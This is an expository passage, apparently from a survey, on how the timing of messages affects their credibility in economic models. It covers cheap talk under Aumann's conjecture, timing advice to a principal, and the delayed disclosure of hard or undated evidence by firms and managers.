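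The evidence on early messages is less one-sided than Charness's results suggest. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2000), in *When are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran a similar experiment in which both players sent messages before choosing, and concluded in Aumann's favour. By Charness's account, players in their version of Aumann's game announced B 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, though they chose it just 19% of the time without messages. Even when both had announced B, they chose it half the time. In a second game, a player who chose A earned the same whatever the other did, and so had no reason to mislead. Players in that game chose B 96% of the time after both had announced it.

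Aumann's argument predicts that contrast, although the second game was also slightly less risky because B was the better choice there if the other player was at least 80% likely to choose it, compared with 87.5% in the first. Charness then used the first game's payoffs in Barcelona with only one player sending a message, and both players chose B in 84% of pairs. Speaking before acting can therefore make trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. The results may have differed because of the number of messages, whether they were sent on paper or by computer, or what the students in each place expected of one another.

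### Why the order should not matter, and a model in which it does

Charness saw no obvious theoretical reason for the effect of order. In both orders, the receiver sees the message but not the act. The sender's plan combines an act and a message, such as "choose B and announce B", and its payoffs are the same whichever comes first. If the receiver will respond to an announcement of B by choosing B, a sender who announces B in Aumann's game earns 9 by choosing B and 8 by choosing A. A sender who thinks ahead would therefore choose B in either order.

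This is a serious objection to the claim that late messages are empty, because it means a report can influence an act that comes before it. A sender who expects people to believe the report may act well in order to benefit from their trust. The objection holds only where that trust makes good conduct worthwhile, as it does in Aumann's game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If the firm's tests are expensive and the buyer will order on the firm's word alone, the buyer's trust gives the firm a reason to skip the tests.

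Zultan (2011), in *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture*, models the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that sends the message, and shows that their order then matters. Each self chooses separately, taking the other's choice as given, so neither can carry out a joint plan. Zultan proves that an equilibrium with full communication exists if the message comes first, but that no equilibrium transmits any information if the act comes first.

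Aumann's payoffs show how a message sent after the act can be empty. By the time the sender chooses a message, the act can't be changed. If the act was A, the sender earns 8 when the receiver chooses B and 7 when the receiver chooses A. If the act was B, the sender earns 9 when the receiver chooses B and 0 when the receiver chooses A. Either way, the sender wants the receiver to choose B and sends whatever message is most likely to achieve that. The message is therefore babbling, meaning that it doesn't depend on the act.

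When the message comes first, the acting self knows what the signalling self said. Suppose receivers respond to "B" with B and to "A" with A. After "B", the acting self does best with B (9 against 8), and after "A" it does best with A (7 against 0). Each message is therefore true, and the signalling self sends "B" because it leads to the better outcome. Babbling is still an equilibrium, so the model allows for distrust like that in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

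In this model, when the act comes first, both players can still choose B because each expects the other to, even though the receiver ignores the sender's message. This may explain the two act-first groups that settled on B. The model is worse at explaining why some senders admitted to having chosen A, since it predicts that the message will be unrelated to the act. In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida develop a different theory, in which receivers believe the sender whenever equilibrium allows it, and they also find that credible communication is sensitive to timing.

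Another explanation, which doesn't assume a second self, is that people may dislike breaking a promise more than misreporting the past. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, tested this with pairs of players who could each contribute to a common project. Only the sender knew whether the return was low, intermediate or high, and the receiver could not see whether the sender contributed. When the return was intermediate, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. The sender earned 10 points more by keeping the money, whatever the receiver did, but gained 60 if the receiver contributed.

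In that intermediate case, senders who could say "I contribute" as they made their decision contributed 33% of the time. Senders who could report only afterwards, with "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed", contributed 18% of the time, close to the 14% among senders who could talk only about the return. Among those who reported afterwards, 88% said they had contributed.

The difference between 33% and 18% is of borderline significance (p = 0.06 on a one-sided test), but incentives can't easily explain it, because keeping the money paid more in every case. Serra-Garcia and colleagues attribute it to an implicit promise in "I contribute" that is missing from "I have contributed". As in Barcelona, a message sent before or with the act improved the sender's conduct, while a report afterwards did not. But these receivers hardly discounted the report for coming late. After "I contribute",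 53% of them contributed, compared with 49% after "I have contributed", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From the sender's acts to the facts

The statements discussed so far are about what the sender did or will do. A late report usually also contains facts, such as test results. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) extends the argument to private facts with a game between two firms.

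Each firm decides whether to invest. Investing costs a firm either 90 or 110, and the investment earns 100 only if the other firm invests too. Each firm also receives x whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The second firm's cost is known to be 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. A firm with a cost of 110 never invests, because it would lose money even if the other firm invested too.

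Without communication, neither firm invests. The second firm would gain 10 if the first also invested and lose 90 if it did not, so at best it could expect 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10. Now let the first firm announce its cost before they both choose. The outcome depends on the sign of x:

- If x is −1, a high-cost firm is slightly worse off when the other invests. It admits to its high cost, an announcement of low cost is credible, and both firms invest when the first firm's cost is low.
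- If x is +1, a high-cost firm gains 1 by persuading the other to invest, so it claims a low cost too. The claim becomes worthless, and nobody invests in any equilibrium.

The second case would be better for both firms if they could invest together, but the extra benefit prevents them from doing so. Baliga and Morris prove more generally that cheap talk cannot change the receiver's behaviour in equilibrium if the receiver has two options and every type of sender wants the receiver to choose the same one, whatever the sender does.

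The announcement in this game is empty when x is positive, even though it comes before either firm acts. A high-cost firm has effectively decided not to invest before it speaks, because no response from the other firm could make investing worthwhile. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) has a similar result for a model in which bad types never cooperate but, like everyone else, want the receiver to. In that model, messages sent before the act are babbling, although even a tiny cost of sending them restores some information if the cost differs between types in the right way.

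So an unverifiable statement loses its value when the sender's act is settled and the sender would gain from misleading the receiver. A sender that has already acted always meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what it now wants from the receiver. The high-cost firm with a negative x, for example, tells the truth although its act is settled. A statement made before the act can still lack credibility if some senders have nothing left to decide.

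When a message is about a fact, acting before sending it affects its credibility only if the action changes whether the sender would gain by lying. Suppose a firm knows whether its product is safe and asks a distributor to take a batch that it hasn't yet made. The batch costs 6 to make and sells for 10, and if the product is unsafe, the firm will pay 7 in claims. The firm would lose 3 by making and selling an unsafe batch, so it has no reason to call an unsafe product safe, and the distributor can believe the firm when it says the product is safe.

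Once the firm has made the batch, it cannot recover the 6 it spent. Selling an unsafe batch now leaves the firm 3 better off than scrapping it, so the firm will call the product safe whether or not it is. Production has given the firm an incentive to mislead that it did not have before. If claims would come to 12 instead of 7, selling an unsafe batch would leave the firm 2 worse off than scrapping it, even after production, and the firm's statement would be as credible as before.

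In the original example, both types of firm want the largest possible order from the start, so the statement "our product is safe" is empty both before and after the firm ships. A buyer who dismisses the July statement because the firm has already shipped is right to dismiss it but wrong about why, and might trust the same statement from a firm that has not shipped yet.

An act can also remove the sender's incentive to mislead. A firm that has withdrawn a product and settled the claims against it may gain nothing more by calling the product safe. Its account of the faults could then be more credible than anything it said while the product was on the market, unless it still relies on its reputation to sell other products.

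Aumann's argument therefore applies most directly when a firm says something like "we tested before we shipped", the buyer could not see whether it did, and the firm wants the order whether or not it ran the tests. Even then, the buyer should take seriously an admission that the firm did not test. If the same July report also promises repairs, the firm still has to decide whether to carry them out, so under Farrell's distinction that promise counts as a message sent before the act.

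## The case that delay can make cheap talk believable

Aumann's argument concerns an irreversible act by the sender. When the receiver is the one who has yet to act irreversibly, a late message can be more credible than an early one, even if it is pure cheap talk. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) gives the clearest model of this. A principal (the receiver) must decide when to do something irreversible, such as launching a product or closing a plant. An adviser (the sender) knows the right time but would prefer a different one. A product manager who wants a bigger empire would launch too soon, and a plant manager who dreads relocating would close too late.

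### Two thresholds for one decision

In one of Grenadier and colleagues' examples, an oil company owns a well and the principal must choose when to start drilling. Everyone can see the oil price X, which fluctuates at random, but only the regional manager, who advises her, knows θ, the amount of oil in the well. Drilling costs I and brings in θX, so the principal gains θX − I. The adviser gains θX − I + b, where b is his bias. A negative b works like an extra cost of drilling, so he wants to wait longer than she does, while a positive b makes him want to drill sooner. Both of them know b, and she cannot pay him for his advice.

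Neither wants to drill as soon as the well would break even, because the price may rise further. If the principal knew θ, she would drill when the price first reached

X_P = β/(β − 1) × I/θ

The adviser would choose

X_A = β/(β − 1) × (I − b)/θ

β is always above one, and it is lower when waiting is more valuable. For instance, β is 2 if the price grows by an average of 5% a year with a volatility of 20%, and both parties discount the future at 14% a year. If β is 2, I is 1, θ is 0.5 and b is −0.25, the well breaks even at a price of 2, the principal wants to drill at 4, and the adviser wants to drill at 5.

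### Why the principal follows late advice

At each moment the adviser says "wait" or "drill", and the principal then decides. Suppose the adviser says "drill" when the price first reaches his own threshold, which is 2.5/θ with these numbers, and that θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

When the price reaches 4, the adviser is still saying "wait". The principal can infer that θ is below 0.625, because the adviser would already have recommended drilling a richer well. Wells below that level have an average θ of about 0.31, and she would not want to drill a well of that size until the price reached 6.4. She is therefore willing to wait, although her ideal price for this well is 4.

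At a price of 5, the adviser says "drill". He would speak at that price only if the well's θ were exactly 0.5, so the principal now knows θ and realises that she should have drilled at 4. Any price above 4 is high enough for this well, so she drills at once because waiting would only add to the delay. The adviser has got the timing he wanted and could not have done better by speaking earlier or later.

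The message "drill" has no direct effect on payoffs and is the same for every well, so only its date conveys information. Grenadier and colleagues show that allowing more messages would add nothing, because a choice of two messages can reproduce any equilibrium in which the principal drills at a threshold price.

The adviser can tell the truth because he tells it too late for the principal to drill earlier than the adviser wants. He could not be as candid if he had to speak at the outset. A principal who learned on the first day that θ was 0.5 would plan to drill at 4, so the adviser would have a reason to understate θ. Grenadier and colleagues prove that, when θ can be anything from 0 to 1, none of the stationary equilibria in which a late-biased adviser conveys information survives if he can speak only once, at the start.

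### A simpler example, and the limit of her patience

An example in the paper's appendix leaves out the oil price. The right date for an investment, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual date and θ, and the adviser wants her to invest one eighth later than θ.

If the adviser can speak only at the start, as in the Crawford–Sobel game described earlier, he can say only whether θ is below or above 1¾. The principal then invests at 1⅜ or 1⅞, and her average squared error is 0.036, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. If he can speak at any time, he says "invest" at θ + ⅛ and she complies. Her average squared error falls to 0.013, and most of the remaining error comes from investing an eighth too late.

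The principal waits for the adviser only until 1⅞. If he has said nothing by then, she knows that θ lies between 1¾ and 2. The midpoint of that range is 1⅞, so investing then is right on average. Anything he could still tell her is not worth a further delay, so she invests regardless of what he says. All advisers with a θ above 1¾ therefore get the same date, although they would have preferred later dates, up to 2⅛, and the principal never learns their exact θ.

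The same happens with the oil well if the principal knows that θ is at least 0.15. With the earlier numbers, she follows the adviser until the price reaches 10 and then drills regardless. The wells still undrilled then have θ between 0.15 and 0.25, and 10 is her best price for the average of them. The manager of the poorest well would have waited for 16.7, and the principal would have waited for 13.3 if she had known how poor it was. She therefore drills the poorest wells too early and most others too late.

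A larger bias makes her stop waiting sooner. Once b is below about −0.74, she does not wait for advice at all. She drills at a price of about 3.5, which is the right price for an average well, and the adviser's messages carry no information.

### Why advice to hurry is harder to believe

Now let b be +0.25. When θ is 0.5, the adviser would like to drill at a price of 3, while the principal would still like to drill at 4. Suppose again that he says "drill" at his own threshold. When she hears it at 3, she infers that θ is 0.5 and waits until the price reaches 4. She can wait because the advice came early, whereas she could not go back and drill sooner when it came late.

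The adviser can foresee this. If she believes that he speaks at his own threshold, he can get her to drill at 3 by saying "drill" at 2.25, as the manager of a richer well would. Every manager is tempted to exaggerate in the same way, so she can no longer tell from an early "drill" how rich the well is.

The adviser can still communicate some information, but only vaguely. With these numbers, in the most informative stationary equilibrium, the principal drills only at prices of 3, 9, 27 and so on. The adviser says "drill" at 3 if θ is between one third and 1, and at 9 if it is between one ninth and one third. Speaking repeatedly gains them nothing, because a single message at the start could achieve the same result. Grenadier and colleagues add in their *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* that this adviser's messages become vaguer as the price becomes more volatile. Volatility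 makes waiting more valuable to the principal, which widens their disagreement.

This difficulty disappears when the adviser has hard evidence. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a similar decision in which the adviser can run tests but cannot hide or fake the results. In this model, an adviser who favours haste reveals everything immediately, while one who slightly favours delay still gets the timing he wants.

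### What the delay costs

A late-biased adviser gives the principal exact information, but only after the best time for her to act has passed. The table shows how much she loses as a result, calculated from Grenadier and colleagues' formulas with β = 2, I = 1 and θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each percentage compares her expected gain with what she could expect if she knew θ from the start. The figures for an early-biased adviser assume the most informative stationary equilibrium.

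| Size of the bias | Adviser prefers delay | Adviser prefers haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 80% |
| 1 or more | 75% | 75% |

A principal who ignores the adviser also gets 75%. A late-biased adviser with a bias of 0.25 therefore gives her most of the possible gain from information, but she does only four percentage points better than a principal with a hasty adviser. The two advisers differ much more in how precisely they inform her than in how much they help her.

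Grenadier and colleagues prove that, without payments, she cannot do better than wait for a late-biased adviser to speak, even by committing in advance to a rule that sets a threshold price for each report of θ. Such a rule could help with a hasty adviser, but she would be tempted to break it once she knew θ. If the hasty adviser's bias is small, she may do better to let the adviser decide. At a bias of 0.1, she gets about 97% by listening and 99% by delegating, but at 0.25 she gets 92% by listening and 89% by delegating.

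Delay is harmful only by the principal's own standard. If a chief executive is too eager to launch products, an unbiased adviser will seem to her to favour delay. She will follow his advice for the reasons already given, and the product will launch at the right time for the firm.

The adviser also speaks sooner if the principal has another source of information. In an extension of the model, news that reveals θ to her may arrive at any time. He then gains less by waiting, because she may learn θ and drill before he speaks. The effect can be small. If such news arrives once a year on average, the paper's equations imply that the adviser in the first example speaks at a price of about 4.8 instead of 5.

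With a late-biased adviser, the game has other equilibria besides the one in which he reveals θ exactly. One is a babbling equilibrium, as in other cheap-talk games, and in others the adviser speaks only at certain prices. But when θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the principal and every type of adviser prefer the equilibrium with exact revelation to any other stationary equilibrium.

### Several senders and a receiver who can wait

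In the drilling example, the sender chooses to delay. A receiver who can postpone her own decision may also learn the truth from several senders, possibly without waiting at all. In *Wait and See*, Eső and Fong (2008) model two experts who both know the facts, communicate by cheap talk, and want different decisions from the receiver. Delay hurts all three, and the receiver cannot commit to waiting.

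Suppose first that the receiver must decide immediately. The right decision is a number between 0 and 1. One expert wants a decision 0.3 higher than the right one, and the other wants a decision 0.3 lower. The first reports 0.55 and the second reports 0.45, so at least one is lying. If the truth is 0.45, the receiver can deter the first expert's lie only by choosing a number below 0.45, because that expert prefers any higher number in the range to the truth. If the truth is 0.55, she can deter the second expert's lie only by choosing a number above 0.55. No number is both below 0.45 and above 0.55, so she cannot rely on both experts to tell the truth.

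If the decision maker can wait, she can respond to disagreement between two experts with a delay that hurts both. In Eső and Fong's equilibrium, each expert reports the truth in every period, and she acts as soon as the reports agree. An expert who lies only causes a delay, because the other keeps telling the truth and she will not act until the reports match. She is willing to wait because she expects the experts to agree in the next period. Both therefore tell the truth at once, and she decides without delay. This works whatever the size and direction of the experts' biases, provided that learning the truth is worth a one-period wait to her.

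The receiver waits because of what she expects the experts to do, but nothing forces them to do it, and every equilibrium of the game without waiting remains possible. But when the decision is a choice along a single scale and the experts are biased in opposite directions, no other equilibrium is better for both of them, so they have no shared reason to abandon the one with waiting. A known deadline for the decision is a more serious threat, because the experts may prefer to say nothing useful until then.

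Experts who know the facts imperfectly can disagree honestly, and then some waiting actually takes place. The earlier version of the paper, Eső and Fong's *Wait and See* (2007), analyses a case where one expert wants the decision to be higher by b and the other wants it lower by b. The receiver has no prior idea of the right decision. The experts first tell each other privately what they have observed. If the expert who favours a higher decision reports the higher number, they babble for a time equal to 2b times the gap between their reports. Otherwise they do not wait. In either case, they then announce the average of their reports, and the receiver adopts it.

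The wait is just long enough to cancel the gain from exaggerating. An expert who exaggerates slightly in his favoured direction moves the decision by half that amount, which gains him b per unit of exaggeration. The exaggeration also lengthens the wait at a rate of 2b, but only when the reports differ in the direction of the biases. This happens half the time, so his expected loss is also b per unit. As the experts' observations become more accurate, the expected wait shrinks to zero.

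The receiver is willing to wait as long as necessary in this case because she knows nothing without the experts. In the 2008 version she has some idea of the answer. Eső and Fong's equilibrium for that version requires her to be willing to wait longer for the truth than either expert would wait to get his own way, because otherwise a patient expert could outlast her.

### Which late messages the argument covers

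In both models, the receiver's decision is still open when the message arrives, and the message is about that decision. Neither model covers a sender who acts first and explains afterwards. In the drilling example, it is the principal who cannot go back, which removes her reason for resisting the advice. The models also don't cover the buyer who had to order in June, before the firm's report arrived in July.

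The principal must also know which way the adviser is biased. When an adviser with a bias of −0.25 says "drill" at a price of 5, he reveals a θ of 0.5, and she should drill immediately. If his bias were secretly +0.25 and he also spoke at his own threshold, θ would be only 0.3, and she should wait until the price reached 6.7.

The same firm can be biased toward acting early or late, depending on the decision. While it is trying to sell its product, it wants the buyer to order soon, so it resembles the hasty adviser, and a buyer who can wait has good reason to wait. Once the product is on sale, a regulator may have to decide when to withdraw it. If the firm does not bear all the harm the product causes, it will want a later withdrawal than the regulator does. Its statement that the product should now be withdrawn is then credible without proof, because the firm would have preferred to keep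 selling if it could justify doing so even by its own standard.

The regulator should act on that statement at once, but the statement also shows that the best date for withdrawal has passed. The argument doesn't support anything else the firm says at the same time, such as a claim that it discovered the fault only last week. The regulator has not been waiting for that claim to make a decision, and the firm would want the regulator to believe it whether or not it is true.

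## Why a sender with good news may also wait

A firm that tells a regulator it found a fault only last week is asking the regulator to take the date on trust, unless it has hard evidence, such as laboratory records that prove the date. All the models that follow assume hard evidence. In the model of release under scrutiny, a good sender only gained by speaking early, but in each of these models it may also lose something by doing so, which can give it a reason to wait.

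### Waiting for public news

In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) study a manager who may have proof of what a company is worth. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has it. They add a public announcement on a known date, such as another company's earnings, which will move the share price of a silent company up or down.

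Suppose the manager can prove a value of 52, and a silent company trades at 50. Disclosing now would fix the price at 52. But in a month, public news will move the price of a silent company to either 60 or 40, with equal probability. If it goes to 60, the manager can stay silent and get 60. If it goes to 40, the manager can disclose and get 52. Compared with disclosing now, waiting therefore lowers the price by 2 in the first month and raises it by 4 on average afterwards. A manager who cares equally about the month before the news and the month after it will wait. A manager who can prove a value of 58 will disclose now, because waiting would lower the price by 8 at first and raise it by only 1 on average later.

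Acharya and colleagues derive the silent prices rather than assume them, and find the same effect. Before the announcement, some managers withhold news that would raise the share price at once, but only if the announcement is partly informative about the company. An irrelevant announcement would not move the silent price, and if the announcement revealed the company's exact value, the silent price could not end up above that value.

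As the announcement date approaches, a manager who waits has to put up with the lower price for less time, while the chance of a favourable announcement is worth as much as before. Just before the date, even managers with very good news therefore prefer to wait. Acharya and colleagues call this an "information blackout". Investors learn almost nothing from a few more days of silence at that point, since hardly any manager would have spoken. The blackout disappears if the announcement is equally likely to come at any moment.

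Once the announcement is out, bad public news triggers disclosures and good news slows them, but only because managers could have disclosed beforehand. If the public news came first, bad news would lower both the price a manager had to beat and the value the manager could probably prove. These effects would cancel, leaving the probability of disclosure unchanged.

A manager who discloses proof of good news right after bad public news may have held that proof for months. Investors still have no reason to value the company less because of the delay, since the proof establishes the company's value no matter when it is disclosed.

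Public news can also be wrong. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, mention a false statement in November 2022 that the drug company Eli Lilly would give away its insulin. The statement cut the company's market value by an estimated $15 billion. In their model, outside news is either exactly right or pure noise, and investors can't tell which. The prospect of such news still discourages managers from disclosing early, especially when the news is more likely to be right. If the manager then stays silent, investors trust favourable outside news less than unfavourable news, because if the manager is hiding something, it is a low value.

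### Evidence that arrives in pieces

A sender may also wait because more evidence could turn up. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) models a manager who may learn two facts about a company, such as its domestic and foreign sales, over two periods. Investors can tell which fact the manager has disclosed, but not when the manager learned it. That date is unrelated to the company's value.

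Guttman and colleagues compare managers who disclose the same single figure at different times. They prove that the final share price is at least as high after the later disclosure, and strictly higher if the figure is good enough. The result holds in any equilibrium where the two facts are treated alike and a better figure leads to a higher price. They call it surprising because an early discloser might seem less likely to be hiding something.

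Suppose investors have proof of good domestic sales and have heard nothing about foreign sales. The date they received that proof can affect only what they believe about the foreign figure. Imagine 100 managers who disclosed their domestic sales in the first period. Sixty never learned the foreign figure, which averages 50 at their companies. Twenty know it is 30, and twenty know it is 10. The average over all 100 is 38, so no manager who knows the foreign figure would gain by disclosing it.

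Now suppose the domestic figure came out only in the second period. The manager may have learned the foreign figure first. A foreign figure of 30 might have been enough to raise the price of a company that had disclosed nothing, in which case the manager would have disclosed it in the first period. Investors can therefore rule out some of the managers with a hidden 30, say ten. Because 30 is below the average of 38, removing them raises the average for the other 90 to 38.9.

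Late disclosures can still contain worse news on average than early ones, even though investors respond to each more favorably than they would have earlier. In the equilibrium that Guttman and colleagues construct, a manager discloses a single figure in the first period only if it is above a cutoff, but may disclose lower figures in the second. If the manager discloses both figures, the dates make no difference because investors have nothing left to guess.

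Waiting also gives the manager a chance to learn a better figure and disclose that instead. Managers who care most about the early price, for instance because they are about to issue shares, disclose more readily in the first period, so their promptness reflects their need for money rather than their honesty.

### When silence is a good sign

A sender with good news may not need to disclose it if receivers expect bad news to come out. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company that starts in good condition and may deteriorate. Only the manager sees its condition. Proving good condition is expensive, perhaps because the proof would help competitors, while admitting bad condition is free. If outsiders discover that the company is in bad condition, a manager who hid it faces a penalty. They cite GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion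 for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two concealed studies.

Suppose companies deteriorate permanently at a rate of 0.5 a year, and outsiders discover a bad condition at a rate of 0.4 a year. Let the share price run from 0 to 1, and let the penalty for being caught hiding bad news equal what the manager gains from a year and a half at the full price of 1. The expected penalty for hiding bad news is then 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 a year. A manager with bad news gains by hiding it while the price is above 0.6, and is indifferent at 0.6.

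With these numbers, the price of a silent company falls from 1 to 0.6 in about 15 months and stays there for as long as the silence lasts. From that point, managers with bad news confess at random times, at a rate of 0.85 a year. They can't all confess at once, because any company still silent would then be known to be sound, its price would jump to 1, and a manager with bad news would do better to keep quiet.

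Each month, about 10% of silent companies in bad condition confess or are discovered, equivalent to a rate of 1.25 a year. Sound companies all stay silent, so another month of silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of good condition. This just offsets the chance that a sound company has deteriorated during the month.

If proof is expensive enough, managers of sound companies never provide it, because they can get 0.6 by staying silent. Marinovic and Varas conclude that the risk of penalties crowds out the disclosure of good news. A receiver who took the missing proof as a sign of guilt would misjudge these companies.

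The argument depends on a real threat of exposure. When a whistle-blower chooses whether to investigate, some managers must still hide bad news in equilibrium, because otherwise the whistle-blower would have no reason to look. If a company can recover, its manager hides bad news for longer, even at a price that doesn't cover the expected penalties, hoping that there will soon be no bad news to disclose.

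### Costs that the receiver cannot see

Marinovic and Varas assume that everyone knows what disclosure costs. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), only the manager knows. The manager discloses if the company's value minus this cost is at least the market price of a company that stays silent. If the cost is always zero, every manager discloses and unravelling is complete. If it is either zero or infinite, the model becomes Dye's, since a manager facing an infinite cost stays silent, just as one with no information does. Between these extremes, a manager with excellent news may stay silent because the cost is high. Another may disclose bad news because disclosure brings some separate benefit, which the model treats as a negative cost.

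Bertomeu and colleagues fit the model to 19,060 company-years of data on whether managers forecast the next year's earnings. Every company later reports its actual earnings, so the researchers can compare managers who gave a forecast with those who stayed silent. They estimate that a manager whose company went on to beat analysts' expectations by one standard deviation had a 38% chance of giving a forecast, compared with 30% for a manager whose company fell short by the same amount. The chance of silence was therefore 62% in the good case and 70% in the bad one, a likelihood ratio, good to bad, of about 0.89. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would, after silence, lower the probability of the good one only to about 47%.

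The estimated cost varies so much between managers that it is negative for about a third of them. But Bertomeu and colleagues infer it from the managers' choices, so it includes anything besides the news that affects those choices. The estimates also assume that the cost is unrelated to the company's prospects. The model has only one date, so it can explain why a sender with good news says nothing, but not how long the silence should last.

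### Evidence that goes out of date

In Kolb and Zhou's model, the facts change over time, and the sender gets one piece of evidence about them at a random date. At every moment, the sender wants the receiver to be as confident as possible that the product is currently safe.

Let λ₁ be the rate at which safe products become unsafe and λ₀ the rate at which unsafe ones become safe. In the long run, a share p* = λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁) of products is safe. Evidence that is *a* years old supports these beliefs that the product is safe today:

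good evidence: p* + (1 − p*)e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁)a)

bad evidence: p* − p*e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁)a)

If both rates are 0.5 a year, p* is 0.5. Fresh good evidence supports a belief of 1, and fresh bad evidence a belief of 0. After a year, the exponential term is about 0.37, so good evidence supports a belief of 0.68 and bad evidence 0.32. Both beliefs move towards 0.5 as the evidence becomes less relevant. In the example of the firm that finished its tests in March and reported in July, a clean result would be four months old when the buyer saw it and would support a belief of 0.86.

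Suppose first that the receiver can verify the date on the evidence. The receiver starts at even odds, and evidence takes a year on average to arrive. The table shows the case of a sender who gets a test result on the first day.

| Months elapsed | Belief if the sender is silent | Belief on seeing a bad result from day one | Belief on seeing a clean result from day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
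| 12 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A sender with a clean result discloses it at once. Waiting would lead to the same belief after disclosure, but until then receivers would hold the lower belief they have about any silent sender.

A sender with a bad result waits about 15 months, until disclosing it does no more harm than silence. After that, the sender does better by disclosing. Evidence arrives only once in this model, so a receiver who has seen the bad result stops wondering why no clean one has appeared, and the receiver's belief rises towards 0.5. If the sender stays silent, the belief remains at 0.36. The length of the wait does not depend on how patient the sender is.

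### Passing off old evidence as fresh

Without a verifiable date, the receiver must guess how old the evidence is, and a sender with a clean result may gain by waiting. Suppose the receiver is 80% confident that the product is safe, and the sender discounts the future at 10% a year. If the receiver expected senders to disclose clean results at once, every clean result would seem fresh. A sender who waited a month would lose 0.2 of belief for that month, equivalent to about 0.017 of a year at full belief. But the result would then look a month younger than it was, which would raise later belief by about 0.04 at first. This advantage would fade, but the total gain would be about 0.038 in the same units. The sender would therefore wait, so immediate disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

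When both switching rates are 0.5, the same is true for any starting belief above about 55%. Senders whom the receiver already trusts therefore have the most reason to hold back good evidence, because they lose the least by staying silent.

Kolb and Zhou fully describe what happens next for the case where an unsafe product never becomes safe again, so nobody ever discloses a bad result. In one of their examples, a safe product becomes unsafe at a rate of 0.5 a year, evidence takes six months to arrive on average, the sender discounts the future at 50% a year, and the receiver starts out 95% confident. The table gives beliefs calculated from the paper's equations.

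| Months elapsed | Belief if the sender is silent | Belief on seeing a clean, undated result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 22 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

For nearly seven months, senders disclose nothing while clean results accumulate, a phase Kolb and Zhou call stockpiling. Silence is not especially suspicious, because senders with clean results are silent too. At the end of the phase, the receiver still puts the chance that a silent sender's product is safe at 0.72, compared with 0.55 if the evidence were dated.

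From then until about month 22, senders release their clean results at random times, a phase called purging. They can't release the whole stock on one day, because the receiver would know that many of those results were old, and a sender who waited a moment longer could pass for one with a fresh result. At first, the average age of the results released keeps rising, and the receiver's belief after a disclosure falls to 0.78. Later, senders disclose faster, the old stock runs down, and more of the results released are new. That belief then climbs back to 1, and this prospect keeps senders willing to wait even though silence looks worse and worse.

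By month 22, senders have released all the clean results they had held back, and the receiver thinks so badly of silent senders that anyone who gets a clean result discloses it immediately. In this last phase, transparency, the receiver rightly takes every clean result as fresh. If the receiver's starting belief were between 50% and 75%, senders would skip stockpiling and begin with purging. At 50% or below, they would disclose clean results immediately from the beginning.

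Senders can also hold bad evidence longer when it is undated. If unsafe products can become safe again, a sender would like to show that a bad result is old, but can't prove it. Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium in which very impatient senders release bad results together at regular intervals, about every five months in their example. Just after one of these releases, the receiver would assume any bad result was new, so senders hold new ones until the next release, when the receiver will expect a mix of old and new results.

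Removing the dates does not help senders on average. Receivers who understand what senders are doing are not fooled overall, so their average belief at each moment is the same with or without dates. Receivers are worse off without dates because they don't know how old the evidence is and may get it later. A rule that requires verifiable dates would therefore help receivers without hurting senders on average. If the facts never changed, senders in this model would disclose good evidence at once and never disclose bad evidence, so dates would make no difference.

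### What the disagreement turns on

The bad-news view assumes that the receiver is still unsure about the sender after reading the message. In the scrutiny model, a document released just before an election may be forged, and the date affects how likely that seems. Proof of a company's whole value removes all doubt, so investors in Acharya and colleagues' model can ignore the date. In Guttman and colleagues' model, the receiver is still unsure about a second fact, and a later date reduces that doubt. When evidence is undated, the receiver doesn't know how old it is, and the same clean result is worth less in month 12 than in month 7 but more in month 22.

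Both views require an estimate of how often honest senders are late. The scrutiny model includes only good senders who got their material late, while the models of hard evidence also include good senders who chose to wait. If 80% of bad senders and 20% of good ones are late, lateness cuts the odds that a sender is good to a quarter of their prior value. If an approaching announcement leads another 40% of good senders to wait, the odds fall only to three quarters of their prior value.

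The time that evidence normally takes to arrive matters too, because a sender with bad evidence can pass for one who has none yet. In Kolb and Zhou's model with dated evidence, even starting odds and both switching rates at 0.5, the effect is large:

| Average time for evidence to arrive | Time a sender holds a bad result | Belief in a silent sender by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 0.12 |
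| 6 months | 11 months | 0.29 |
| 1 year | 15 months | 0.36 |
| 2 years | 21 months | 0.41 |

A verifiable date shows the receiver when the sender knew, but only once the sender discloses the evidence. In that model, a gap between the date of a test and the release of its result always means that the result was bad. The receiver can already see that from the result, so the gap does not lower the receiver's belief any further.

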